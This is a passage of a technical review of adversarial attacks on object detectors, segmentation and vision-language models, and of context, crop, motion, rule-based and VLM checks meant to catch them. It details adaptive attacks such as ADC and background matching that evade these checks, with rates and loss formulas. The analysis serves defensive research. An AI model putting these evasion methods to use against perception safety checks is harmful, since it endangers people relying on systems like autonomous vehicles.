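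| Attack goal | Dataset | Full knowledge | Substitute system | Full knowledge, one region only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-categorisation | VOC | 80.2% | 81.3% | 59.2% |
| | COCO | 72.7% | 63.9% | 59.2% |
| Hiding | VOC | 86.0% | 73.9% | 79.2% |
| | COCO | 68.6% | 68.9% | 73.5% |
| Appearing | VOC | 65.7% | 65.6% | 32.9% |
| | COCO | 57.1% | 52.0% | 38.6% |

On VOC, mis-categorisation with the substitute system had a fooling rate of 88.05% and a bypass rate of 92.34%, almost the same as with full knowledge. Where the gray-box attack did worse, almost all of the drop was in the fooling rate. On COCO, for example, the fooling rate for mis-categorisation fell from 86.90% to 76.25%, while the bypass rate stayed at about 84%. Autoencoders from different training runs seem to learn similar normal profiles, so keeping their parameters secret gives little protection.

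However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because both systems used the same detector design, check and set of labels, and learned from different photos of the same kind. The zero-query attack, with the same budget of 10, failed about three times out of four on detectors of other designs. ADC might also do much worse against an unfamiliar detector, whose internal features could be structured entirely differently.

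According to the paper, the target system for VOC was trained on the VOC 2007 test set, which also supplies the test images. If this isn't a reporting error, the system had already been trained on the clean versions of the attacked images, which wouldn't normally happen in practice.

### Changing only the victim's region

If the attacker can change only the pixels inside the victim object's box, the joint success rate for mis-categorisation falls to about 59% on both datasets. This restriction is closer to a real attack on a stop sign, where the attacker can reach the sign but not the car behind it.

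Yin and colleagues explain the fall by saying that changes to a single object are more likely to clash with the rest of the scene. Their numbers only partly support this. On VOC, the bypass rate falls only slightly, from 90.51% to 88.70%, while the fooling rate falls from 88.63% to 66.74%. A smaller area gives the attacker fewer pixels to use to change a label, even when there is no check to evade. The paper doesn't report results for an ordinary attack restricted to the same region, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from the smaller area.

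Appearing attacks are weakened most, with a joint success rate of 33% on VOC. Making an object appear in the middle of a background region is apparently easier when the attacker can also change its surroundings. Hiding attacks depend little or not at all on such changes, and on COCO their joint success rate rises from 68.6% to 73.5% when the attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

On COCO, Yin and colleagues found that the joint success rate also tends to fall as the number of objects rises. They suggest that it is harder to change one object consistently when there are more objects around it. The trend is consistent with context having a real effect, but busy scenes also tend to contain smaller objects, and the paper doesn't separate the two factors.

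### Supporting objects that no one planned

In one photo, the attacker wants the detector to label a parked car as a "TV monitor". ADC produces the false label, but the detector also reports a table in part of the car park. In another, the detector labels a car as a "bicycle" and reports a person on top of it. The attacker did not request the table or the person, since the list $C^{*}$ contains the true labels for everything except the victim object.

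The third step may explain this. A region's profile includes the gates, which depend on the features of the other regions. To make the car's region resemble a normal TV monitor, the optimisation can change the car itself or make its surroundings more like those of a TV monitor. If it changes the surroundings enough, the detector reports a new object there. Following the gradients would then produce, as a by-product, the kind of helper objects that Cai and colleagues planned with a co-occurrence table.

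Two selected photos can't show how often this happens. Attacks on a whole image can also produce stray detections by accident, and the paper doesn't show what the ordinary attack did to the same photos. The classification loss in the third step still penalises extra objects, which makes such accidents less likely but doesn't rule them out.

ADC gets the finished scene past SCEME's autoencoders, but doesn't necessarily make it plausible to a person. A TV monitor and a table still make little sense in a car park, and Yin and colleagues' label check, SCENE-BERT, might flag them beside the other cars.

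An attacker facing both kinds of check could supply ADC with a better list of labels. *GLOW* (Bao et al., 2024) describes an attack that could provide one. It chooses the victim object to suit the target label, generates several plans and scores each for consistency. The plans account for geometry as well as categories, which should help avoid mistakes such as a "car" the size of a road sign. ADC's last two steps could then adjust the internal features to match the plan. It is an open question how often all of this would fit within one budget.

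### What the tests left out

ADC changes image files directly. A printed version would have to work under different lighting, distances and viewing angles, and the final adjustment of one level per pixel value seems especially fragile. Saving the image as a JPEG might remove some of that adjustment. Light compression weakened the zero-query attack, which didn't depend on such a small final change.

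The defender in these experiments also never responds to the attack. A defender could retrain the check on images made by ADC, but the attacker could then run ADC against the retrained check, so a fair test would need several rounds.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) tests such training on classifiers for small images. It doesn't use scene context, but its attacks also optimise directly against the detector of adversarial examples. With training against adaptive attacks, 53.8% of the attacks passed the check. Without it, 99.8% passed, and the ROC-AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01. A value so far below chance means that the check almost always scored the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one.

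Yin and colleagues tested ADC on only one check, SCEME, and they conclude that how to model context robustly is still an open problem. SCEME's failure is good evidence that a check can perform well on ordinary attacks and badly on adaptive ones. It is weaker evidence about checks that use a different source of information, such as a second camera or a separate model.

### Later defences under similar attacks

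No published work seems to test a later defence against ADC itself, but several papers since 2022 use the same approach. The attack in *TriScore* (2026) targets an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that don't resemble a classifier's training data. It optimises a weighted combination of two goals, much like the joint problem above, over 40 steps with a budget of 4. The attack caused the classifiers to misclassify at least 99.7% of the time and, at a false positive rate of 5% per image, evaded the detector in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the classifier.

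In that test, almost no attack failed because the classifier gave the right answer, whereas ADC's fooling rate fell by several points. Forty steps may give an attacker more chance to meet both goals than ADC's single final step. But the tasks differ, and making a classifier give any wrong answer is easier than producing a chosen label in a scene with many objects.

The closest test on object detectors is in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, whose check compares an object detector with a segmentation model. The adaptive attack there adds a term that rewards similar outputs from the two models. These are the results on street scenes, where accuracy is mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100:

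| | Detector accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both, with the consistency term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The consistency term makes the two outputs agree more, but still much less than on clean images. Even when this term had almost all the weight, the check detected the attack with a ROC-AUC of 0.95, much better than SCEME did against ADC.

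The attacker's goal was different, however. The attack tries to make both models as wrong as possible, which fills the images with false detections that are difficult to coordinate. ADC makes one chosen change and tries to keep everything else as it was. The consistency score averages over all the objects in an image, so it may barely respond to such a change. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attack hides one of them from the detector. All nine remaining detections have a match, as do nine of the ten objects in the segmentation output. The score is the harmonic mean of these two shares:

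$$C = \frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 0.9}{1.0 + 0.9} \approx 0.95$$

This is above the average for clean images. A missing pedestrian could therefore pass without any adaptive attack, unless the check also examined each disagreement separately.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several defences against adversarial patches, using attackers with full knowledge of the defences, and found mixed results. PAD was largely unaffected, while SAC was easy to bypass. DIFFender and NutNet both rely on generative models, but DIFFender resisted better. The paper attributes this to the random noise DIFFender uses when it processes the image, which makes the attack harder to optimise.

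*SpaNN* (2025) describes a patch detector and an attack with an adjustable weight on evading it. As the weight increased, the patches lost their effect on the target model faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect them, which is what a defender would want. ADC had the opposite result against SCEME, where its bypass rate rose much more than its fooling rate fell. The attack in *SpaNN* also got past several other patch detectors, although it wasn't optimised against them. A defender therefore can't assume that switching to a different check will stop an attack designed to evade the first one.

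A failed adaptive attack can also be misleading. The patch detector in *X-Detect* (2023) comes from research on cameras in shops. When the attack included the detector's actual parameters in its optimisation, it didn't converge on a patch that worked. It did with relaxed parameters, but the different versions of the detector still caught 92% to 100% of the patches. The paper concludes that X-Detect can't be evaded, but the experiment shows only that these attacks failed. A different loss, or splitting the optimisation into smaller steps as in ADC, might have found a solution.

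## Checks based on overlapping crops, motion, written rules and vision-language models

ADC evaded SCEME by using gradients through several networks that all took their input from the same image. Other checks use different evidence. They compare cropped copies of an image, follow an object through a video, apply written rules about what an object looks like, or ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. This evidence may be harder for an attacker to falsify with the same pixels, but most of the attacks in the tests below were less closely tailored to the check than ADC was to SCEME.

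### Comparing overlapping crops

*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies models that give every pixel a label, such as road, car or person. A pixel's label depends partly on its surroundings. An attack optimised on the full image can rely on those surroundings, so it may weaken when the model receives only part of the image.

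The check cuts two squares of 512 by 512 pixels from the image and segments each one separately. The second square starts between 32 and 64 pixels further along and further down, so the two share about 77% to 88% of their area. The check then measures how well the labels in the shared area agree:

$$\mathrm{mIOU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij} + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels with label $i$ in one crop and label $j$ in the other, and $n$ is the number of labels. Suppose the shared area has 1,000 pixels, of which 600 are labelled road and 400 car in the first crop, and 700 road and 300 car in the second. All 300 pixels labelled car in the second crop are also labelled car in the first. The agreement is 600/700 for road and 300/400 for car, which averages to 0.80.

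The check repeats this for $K$ random pairs of crops and takes the mean. A low mean raises an alarm.

The experiments used extreme attacks, designed to replace the segmentation of an entire street photo with a picture of Hello Kitty, a single colour or a different street scene that contained no cars. The ROC-AUC was usually above 0.9 with one pair of crops and at least 0.98 with five or more.

The scene without cars is the most relevant of these targets because an empty street is plausible, so a check on scene context might accept it. The crop check can still detect the attack because the false labels change when the crop moves, even if they make sense together.

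### Why random crops are hard to optimise against

Xiao and colleagues also tested a simpler check, which blurs the image and measures how much the segmentation changes. An attacker who knows the amount of blur can add the blurring step to the network as a first layer and compute gradients through it. The attacker can then make an image that produces the same false segmentation with or without the blur.

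The defender chooses the crops only after receiving the image, so the attacker can't prepare for a particular pair. The adaptive attack by Xiao and colleagues therefore chooses its own random crops at every step. It adds their gradients to the gradient for the whole image, pushing each crop towards the matching part of the false scene. The table shows the ROC-AUC for one of their attack methods on one segmentation model, with the empty street as the target:

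| Check | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Medium blur | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Strong blur | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 pair of crops | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 5 pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 pairs | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Across all tests with at least five pairs, the lowest ROC-AUC against an adaptive attack was 0.90, much better than SCEME achieved against ADC.

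Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attack fails because there are so many possible crops. A 2048 by 1024 pixel image has about 630 million pairs of crops. But that number overstates the difficulty, because crops a few pixels apart are nearly identical. An attack that uses 50 crops per step for 300 steps covers about 15,000 crops, which is a fair sample.

An attacker can also optimise against random crops by aiming for a good average result over all of them. An image that keeps its false labels in nearly every crop will pass whichever ones the defender picks. The experiments show that this is hard within about 300 steps and a root-mean-square change of about 15 levels, but leave open whether a longer attack, or one with better-balanced losses, would succeed.

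The check requires a lot of computation from both sides. With 50 pairs of crops, the attacker computes 51 gradients per step instead of one, and the defender has to segment 100 crops for every image. The attacker does this work once per altered image, but a vehicle would have to run the check on every camera frame.

Xiao and colleagues found that their attacks rarely transferred to another segmentation model, even one of the same design trained from a different random start. That gave the defender some protection in 2018, but it looks less dependable now that Cai, Tan and Asif have fooled an unseen segmentation model by optimising their attack against several models together.

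### Local attacks pass the crop check

*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) tests a check that compares 50 random overlapping crops. The test used street photos and four segmentation networks, with attacks that weren't designed to evade the check.

| What the attacker changes | Pixels that get a wrong label | ROC-AUC of the crop check |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 82–92% | 0.89–1.00 |
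| One patch in the centre | 4–60% | 0.65–0.71 |
| All of the static background | 12–14% | 0.57–0.61 |
| A few patches of background | 1.7–43% | 0.50–0.59 |

When the attacker changed only a few patches of background, the check did little better than chance. One likely reason is that the score averages over the whole shared area. If an attack only erases one car, most labels still agree between crops.

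That can't be the full explanation, because on one network a central patch gave 60% of the pixels a wrong label and the crop check still reached only 0.65. The false labels must have been fairly stable from crop to crop, or the scores for clean images must have varied a lot.

A different check in the same paper did much better, reaching 0.87 or more in every setting. Much like SCEME, it tests whether the network's internal features are typical of any known label. It was also trained on attacked examples, which gave it an advantage.

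The crop check did well against an adaptive attacker who tried to relabel the whole scene. The 2018 experiments didn't test the easier task of relabelling a single stop sign.

### Whether an object moves like its label

In video, a defender can also check for consistency over time, which is how AdvIT identified altered frames in 2019. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues presented in 2023, checks more specifically whether an object's motion matches its label.

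As *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) explains, PercepGuard uses a recurrent neural network to predict an object's category from the sequence of boxes around it alone, then compares the prediction with the detector's label. In the version that *FlyTrap* (2025) tested, the sequence covers the last ten frames.

Suppose an attacker makes the detector label an oncoming car as a "person". The car's box is wider than it is tall and grows quickly as the car approaches. The recurrent network therefore predicts "car", and the mismatch raises an alarm. The check works even if the car is the only object in the picture.

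The recurrent network never receives the pixels, so to evade it an attacker has to make the detector output a false label and boxes that change shape and position as expected for an object with that label. The attacker also has to sustain this over several frames as the distance and viewing angle change.

Stop signs and speed-limit signs both stand still on poles, and their boxes move in almost the same way as a vehicle drives past. Motion is therefore of very little use for detecting the standard example of a context attack. Hidden objects are also a problem for this method, because without boxes there is no track to classify.

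PercepGuard's published detection rate is 99% and its published false positive rate is 5%, both apparently counted per track. *Fight Fire with Fire* tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack caused cars to be classified as pedestrians, and reports an F1 score of 0.781. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The published rates would give about 0.97 on equal numbers of clean and attacked tracks. The sequences had to be constructed for the test, and the paper describes this as difficult, so the gap may partly reflect how it was done.

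### Attacks on the boxes

An attacker can also leave the label unchanged and falsify the position. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents an attack that shifts an object's box slightly, so that the vehicle predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes, because the boxes labelled "car" still moved like those of a car.

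*FlyTrap* describes an attack on systems that use a camera to follow a chosen target. The attack makes the system misjudge its distance from the target and come too close. PercepGuard flagged one version of the attack 2.8% of the time, which is below PercepGuard's published false positive rate.

Both results are consistent with the 99% figure, because PercepGuard checks for false labels and these attacks don't use any. But they show that the check is narrow. The system that relies on the camera needs both correct labels and correct positions, and an attacker can target whichever is less well protected.

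*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses objects' earlier motion to predict their positions, then looks for detections that don't match. It reports a 98% success rate and 91% recall in detecting fake cars in LiDAR data, at 41 checks per second. It leaves smaller objects to future work.

A defender can also write such rules by hand. *PerceMon* (2021), a monitoring tool tested in a driving simulator, includes two examples:

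- an object that the detector reports with high confidence, away from the edge of the image, must also have been there in the previous frame;
- an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%.

It is easy to see what these rules require and what they allow. If overlap means the shared area divided by the combined area, a box can move sideways by just over half its width in one frame and still pass. A slow drift of a few pixels per frame is far below that limit, and a false label that lasts through the whole clip breaks neither rule.

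Ordinary detector errors can violate the rules. *PerceMon* notes that detectors often lose an object for a frame or report it with low confidence, then find it again. The rule about the previous frame raises a false alarm each time the object returns.

### Joining a classifier to written rules

Rules can also describe the object itself. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduces KEMLP, which combines a main traffic-sign classifier with simpler auxiliary models that recognise features such as an octagonal border or the digits on a sign. KEMLP weighs all the outputs to try to give the correct label, rather than raising an alarm.

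There are two kinds of rule. A permissive rule names something that is enough to establish the label, such as "if the sign is an octagon, it is a stop sign". A preventive rule names something the label requires, such as "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon". For any one sign, the two rules use separate auxiliary models, but rules for different signs can share a model. All signs with the same border, for example, use the same preventive model. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the sign is a stop sign, KEMLP computes

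$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big( b_o + w_* \mathbb{1}[o = s_*] + \sum_{i} w_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_{j} w_j \mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j] \Big)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $s_*$ the main classifier's output, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ the outputs of the permissive and preventive models. Each term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w$ and the offset $b_o$ come from training.

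Suppose an attacker has made the main classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In this invented example, the main classifier has a weight of 1, each octagon rule has a weight of 1.5, and the offset is 0.

| Which auxiliary models detect the octagon | Score for "stop sign" | Score for "not a stop sign" | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.0 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Only the preventive one | 3.0 | 4.0 | 27% |
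| Neither | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8% |

If both auxiliary models work, KEMLP overrules the main classifier. With these weights, an attacker can prevent this by making only the permissive model miss the octagon, because the preventive rule can reject a stop sign but can't establish one. This may be a weak point, since Gürel and colleagues train permissive models to avoid false detections even if they miss some real ones.

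These rules are about the sign rather than the street around it, so they would work just as well on a cropped sign. All the test images were cropped signs of 32 by 32 pixels. PhySense, a 2024 system, reportedly combines several kinds of cue in one check.

### When the auxiliary models help

Gürel and colleagues also prove a condition under which KEMLP is more accurate than the main classifier alone. It assumes that, for a given true label, the models make their mistakes independently of one another, on clean and on attacked images alike. If there are $n$ models of each kind and they are all equally good, the condition is

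$$\gamma_D > \sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1} \ln \frac{1}{1-\alpha_*}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \gamma_D = \frac{\alpha_{*,D} - \tfrac{1}{2} + n(\alpha_D - \epsilon_D)}{n+1}$$

and it must hold both for clean images and for attacked ones, which $D$ stands for. The main classifier's accuracy is $\alpha_{*,D}$ on each kind of image and $\alpha_*$ overall. For a permissive model, $\alpha_D$ is how often it detects the feature when the answer is yes, and $\epsilon_D$ how often it does so when the answer is no. For a preventive model, they are how often it reports the feature missing when the answer is no and when it is yes.

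The auxiliary models can be fairly weak if there are enough of them and an attack doesn't degrade them much. For example, if clean and attacked images are equally common, the main classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, and $\alpha_D = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_D = 0.1$, then the condition fails with six models of each kind but holds with seven.

The traffic-sign system has far fewer, with one permissive and one preventive rule for each of its 12 signs. If the task is treated as a yes-or-no question about one sign, $n$ is 1. In the sticker test below, the main classifier had an overall accuracy of 52.5%, so the right-hand side is about 1.22. The left-hand side can't exceed 0.75 even with perfect auxiliary models, so the condition isn't met. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so KEMLP can still help. It did help in the experiments, though the theorem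 doesn't guarantee this.

### Results on traffic signs

For the sticker test, Gürel and colleagues added stickers from an earlier attack to 40 images of stop signs. The main classifier alone got 2 right (5%). With KEMLP it got 35 right (87.5%), and accuracy on clean images stayed at 100%.

A main classifier trained on images with simulated patches scored 90% without any rules, slightly more than KEMLP with the ordinary classifier. Adding KEMLP to the patch-trained classifier raised the score to 100%. Patch training and KEMLP seem to complement each other, although with 40 images, each image counts for 2.5 percentage points.

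Faint changes over the whole sign were harder to resist. These are the accuracies for all 12 signs:

| Perturbation budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main classifier | 99.4% | 67.3% | 43.1% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| With KEMLP | 98.3% | 85.4% | 71.8% | 48.9% | 26.1% |

The attacker had full knowledge of the main classifier and optimised only against it, yet KEMLP's accuracy fell by half at a budget of 16. The perturbation must have damaged the auxiliary models too, or left them unable to outvote the main one. Most of the auxiliary models share the main classifier's network design, which makes an attack on one more likely to affect the others.

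The way KEMLP's weights were trained also favoured the defence in these results. Gürel and colleagues simulated attacks during training by flipping the main classifier's output in some examples, which taught KEMLP to rely more on the rules. They reported results for the share of flipped outputs that worked best on each test, which was 40% for the sticker test and 80% for the test in the table. A defender couldn't choose the share this way without knowing which attack to expect. With a fixed share of 50%, they still found consistent improvements.

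Attacking the whole of KEMLP is harder because the auxiliary models first cut the border or the contents out of the image with conventional software that doesn't provide gradients. Gürel and colleagues instead trained a substitute network to imitate KEMLP's answers and attacked that. This black-box attack is a much weaker test of KEMLP than ADC was of SCEME. An attacker could replace the cutting step with a smooth approximation, or cut the image once and optimise the perturbation against the main and auxiliary models together. The stickers weren't adaptive, since their designers had created them for an earlier classifier with no rules.

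Writing the rules also takes expert work. Gürel and colleagues used only 12 of the 43 signs in the German collection because the full set would have needed many more detailed rules. Scenes vary far more than signs, and few facts about them are as fixed as the shape of a stop sign.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model could replace many handwritten rules. The defender shows it the image, marks the detector's box and asks whether a speed-limit sign makes sense there. The model can use the stop line, the zebra crossing and the sign's octagonal shape, whereas SCENE-BERT is restricted to a list of labels. It can also explain its answer, which would help a person decide whether an alarm is real.

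A vision-language model adds general knowledge, but its view of the scene isn't independent, because it receives the same altered pixels as the detector. An attacker can include the model in the optimisation if its parameters are public, and may be able to do so if only part of the model is public. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) point out in *VALD* that many of these models use public image encoders such as CLIP, so an attacker often knows an important part of the system.

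The answers can be wrong even when there is no attack. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the small model rejected about one in ten ordinary COCO objects, which is a high rate for a check that runs on every object in every frame.

### Stable answers and plausible ones

Several recent defences of vision-language models look similar to a context check but test something else. VALD protects a model that describes images. It makes ten altered copies of each image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring or JPEG compression, and then works in stages:

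1. The image encoder turns the original and the copies into lists of numbers. If the copies are close enough to the original, VALD accepts the image and the model answers as usual.
2. Otherwise, the model describes all 11 versions. If the descriptions have similar meanings, VALD keeps the original answer.
3. If they differ, a larger language model receives only the texts and writes a new description from what most of them have in common.

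The threshold for the first stage lets about 95% of clean images through, which keeps computation low. The second stage clears about another 1%. In one example, the language model keeps a red and white stop sign, which several of the descriptions mention, and drops "cars parked", which appears in only one.

VALD checks whether descriptions of altered copies of an image agree, without checking whether a stop sign belongs in the scene. It would accept a cow in a kitchen if all the copies showed one, and it might reject an ordinary street if the description changed after blurring. PDA, another defence from 2026, applies the same principle to reworded questions. The crop check by Xiao and colleagues also belongs with these methods, since it measures whether labels stay the same, not whether they fit together.

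An attacker needs a coherent false scene to pass a plausibility check, but one that survives cropping and blurring to pass a stability check. An image could conceivably do both, but an attack built for only one may fail the other. Attackers are already working on stability, as one of the three attacks that Kadvil and colleagues use to test VALD includes cropping in its optimisation.

### Hiding an object by matching the background

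If a defender uses a vision-language model to judge plausibility, the attacker can try to give that model a coherent false scene. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, March 2026) describes such an attack, though mainly as a way to protect privacy.

Earlier attacks hid an object by suppressing the model's internal response to that part of the image. The model often replaced the hidden object with invented ones, so a defender would notice something wrong. In one example, the model left the person out of its description of a park, but added a fire hydrant and described the scene as an abstract painting.

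Guesmi and Shafique instead make the object's features resemble those of the background. The image encoder divides a picture into small squares and represents each one as a vector. Their attack changes the pixels so that the vectors inside the object's box, $Z_r$, have the same average and spread as the background vectors, $Z_b$:

$$L_{\mathrm{stat}} = \|\mu(Z_r) - \mu(Z_b)\|^2 + \|\sigma(Z_r) - \sigma(Z_b)\|^2$$

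Very different sets of vectors can have the same average and spread, so the attack adds a term that pulls each vector in the box towards a weighted mix of background vectors, with more weight on those it already resembles. Another term keeps the background vectors as they were, so that the rest of the scene doesn't change. A small penalty keeps the pixel changes smooth. The attack applies the three feature terms to four of the encoder's later layers at once.

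Guesmi and Shafique's attack closely resembles ADC's hiding attack, which made an object's features look normal for "background". Their attack fits the features to the surroundings in the same picture, rather than to one specific check as ADC did.

They tested the attack on three models, LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, using photos from ImageNet and COCO. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and received the object's box. The results on COCO, compared with VIP, an attack that suppresses the model's response, were:

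| Model | Object missing from description, VIP | Object missing from description, background matching | Other objects kept, VIP | Other objects kept, background matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 80% | 89% | 42% | 77% |
| BLIP-2 | 83% | 92% | 45% | 79% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88% | 95% | 48% | 82% |

Background matching hides the object slightly more often and leaves much more of the description intact, and together these effects make an attack hard to notice from the description alone.

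The paper also reports that the attack reduces the share of invented objects on COCO to between 18% and 23%, compared with 52% to 58% with VIP. This share is supposed to come from a separate test, in which another model searches the image for each newly mentioned object. Yet in 23 of the 24 attack results across both datasets, the share of invented objects and the share of objects kept add up to exactly 100%. The two measures are defined differently, so this would rarely happen by chance. It is safer to treat them as one result than as two that support each other.

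An attack that hides an object sometimes makes the model describe a different object in its place. In an underwater photo, the model described the hidden object as a sea urchin on a coral reef, and the attack counted as a success because the original object was missing from the description. This is the hardest outcome for a context check to catch, because the false object fits the scene. The attacker didn't need a co-occurrence table to choose the sea urchin, because the surrounding features led the model to that description.

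The experiment doesn't test a vision-language model as a checker. Leaving an object out of a description is also weaker evidence than answering "no" to a direct question about it, and a defender could ask about pedestrians every time. The budget was 0.2, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be 51 levels, five times the budget in most object-detector tests.

To defeat a detector and a vision-language checker together, an attacker would have to add the detector's loss to this optimisation and make both models miss the same object. The two goals don't conflict in the way that a false label and a familiar context can, because the attacker wants both models' outputs to match those for an ordinary piece of road. These experiments don't test whether one small perturbation can achieve this, or whether the matched features would survive the crops and blurring that VALD uses.

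## Context as a source of error: distant patches and unusual but genuine scenes

Context checks use an object's surroundings to help expose a false label, but the surroundings can also cause errors. An attacker can use one part of an image to change a detector's output for another, and a real object in an unusual place can look like an attack.

### A patch that never touches the object

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put an adversarial patch in the corner of each image to try to make a detector miss objects elsewhere. The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, less than 6% of the area. They used only images where the patch overlapped no object of the category under attack.

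The detector was YOLOv2, which divides an image into a grid and predicts several boxes for each cell. Each box gets an objectness score and a probability for every category, and multiplying the two gives the confidence score. The attack doesn't target objectness. It lowers the probability of one chosen category, such as "person", wherever the image really contains such an object. The attacker solves

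$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\; L\big(f(x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m),\, t\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ holds the patch's pixels, $f$ is the detector and $t$ is the output the attacker wants. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, so no pixel outside the patch changes. Inside it there is no perturbation budget.

On VOC, patches made for individual images lowered mean average precision from 76.0 to 55.4. Saha and colleagues also made one reusable patch for each category, optimising it on half of the images and testing it on the other half. These patches lowered the score from 76.9 to 56.2. Saha and colleagues removed false detections at the patch before scoring, so the fall comes mainly from real objects that the detector missed or reported with less confidence.

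A white square, a square of random noise and a patch with out-of-context content each changed the score by less than half a point, so covering the corner or putting something odd there does little harm by itself. The attack may depend more on signals from one corner being able to reach every other part of the image than on the detector's knowledge of which objects belong together.

The effect varied widely between categories. The reusable patches lowered average precision from 79 to 30 for aeroplanes and from 88 to 42 for trains, but only from 75 to 65 for people, and hardly at all for dining tables. On street photos from another dataset, KITTI, the score fell from 59 to 32 for cars and from 52 to 34 for people. Saha and colleagues added the patches digitally and always in the same corner, so we can't tell how well a poster on a wall would work.

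### Training a detector to rely less on its surroundings

Saha and colleagues then tried to limit how much each detection depends on pixels outside its box. Their main method, Grad-Defense, measures the influence of each position $(i,j)$ in one of the detector's internal layers on the confidence $y^c$ of a detection:

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \hat{\beta}_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{context}} = -\sum_{(i,j) \in B} \hat{\beta}_{ij}$$

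$A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature $k$ at that position, and $B$ is the box around the object. The values $\hat{\beta}_{ij}$ add up to 1 over the whole image. If 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, the extra loss is −0.7, and training pushes it towards −1. The detector also trains on its ordinary loss.

They compared this with cruder methods. One was to paste objects from one photo into another, so that the surroundings no longer help to predict the label. Another was to shrink the filters in the later layers to a single position, which stops those layers from combining information across the image. They also tried adversarial training, which adds patched images to the training data. The table gives mean average precision with the reusable patches:

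| Detector | Clean images | With patch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Training with pasted objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| Single-position filters in later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |

The single-position filters made the patch completely ineffective but lowered the score on clean images by 17 points. Losing context explains only part of that drop, because smaller filters also reduce what the network can learn. Grad-Defense lowered the clean score by less than a point and nearly halved the fall caused by the patch. It also had the highest score under attack, even though Saha and colleagues attacked the defended detector separately instead of reusing patches made for the ordinary one.

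Grad-Defense helped less with detecting people than the average suggests, although people are the category that matters most in the paper's example of a self-driving car. With the patch present, it raised average precision for people only from 65 to 67, compared with an increase from 30 to 51 for aeroplanes. The defence reduces the detector's dependence on distant pixels, but enough dependence remains for an attacker to exploit.

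### When a separate check can help

A defender could respond by separating the two uses of context. The detector would label an object mainly from the object's own pixels, and a separate check would use the surroundings only to decide whether to raise an alarm, not to change the label. Yin and colleagues take a similar view in their paper on SCENE-BERT, which presents context checks as an addition to methods that examine individual objects.

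Existing systems achieve only part of this separation. SCEME does not change Faster R-CNN's labels, but it takes its features from the same network, and those features depend on the whole image. A patch in the corner could therefore alter both an object's label and the features SCEME uses to check it. SCENE-BERT is a separate model, but if a patch hides every pedestrian from the detector, SCENE-BERT receives a sentence that mentions no pedestrians and may look ordinary.

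Even a separate network with its own access to the image can be fooled along with the detector. Saha and colleagues trained one to recognise their patches, and it was right on 98% of the patched images. When they added a term to the attack that rewarded fooling this network too, its accuracy fell to 6%, while the detector's mean average precision under attack rose only from 56.2 to 57.7. Blurring the image raised the detector's score to 71.5 when the attacker didn't expect it, but patches optimised to withstand the blur brought it down to 53.3.

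The separation therefore holds best when the detector makes little use of distant pixels and the attacker can't influence the check's evidence through the same image. A second camera at a different angle or a stored map would be a better source of that evidence than another network with the same input. Saha and colleagues didn't combine Grad-Defense with a context check, so the benefit of using both remains unmeasured.

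The effect of an alarm also depends on how the system responds to it. If a vehicle ignores every object that triggers an alarm, the context check has the same effect as a missed detection, even though the object's label never changed.

### Real scenes that look wrong

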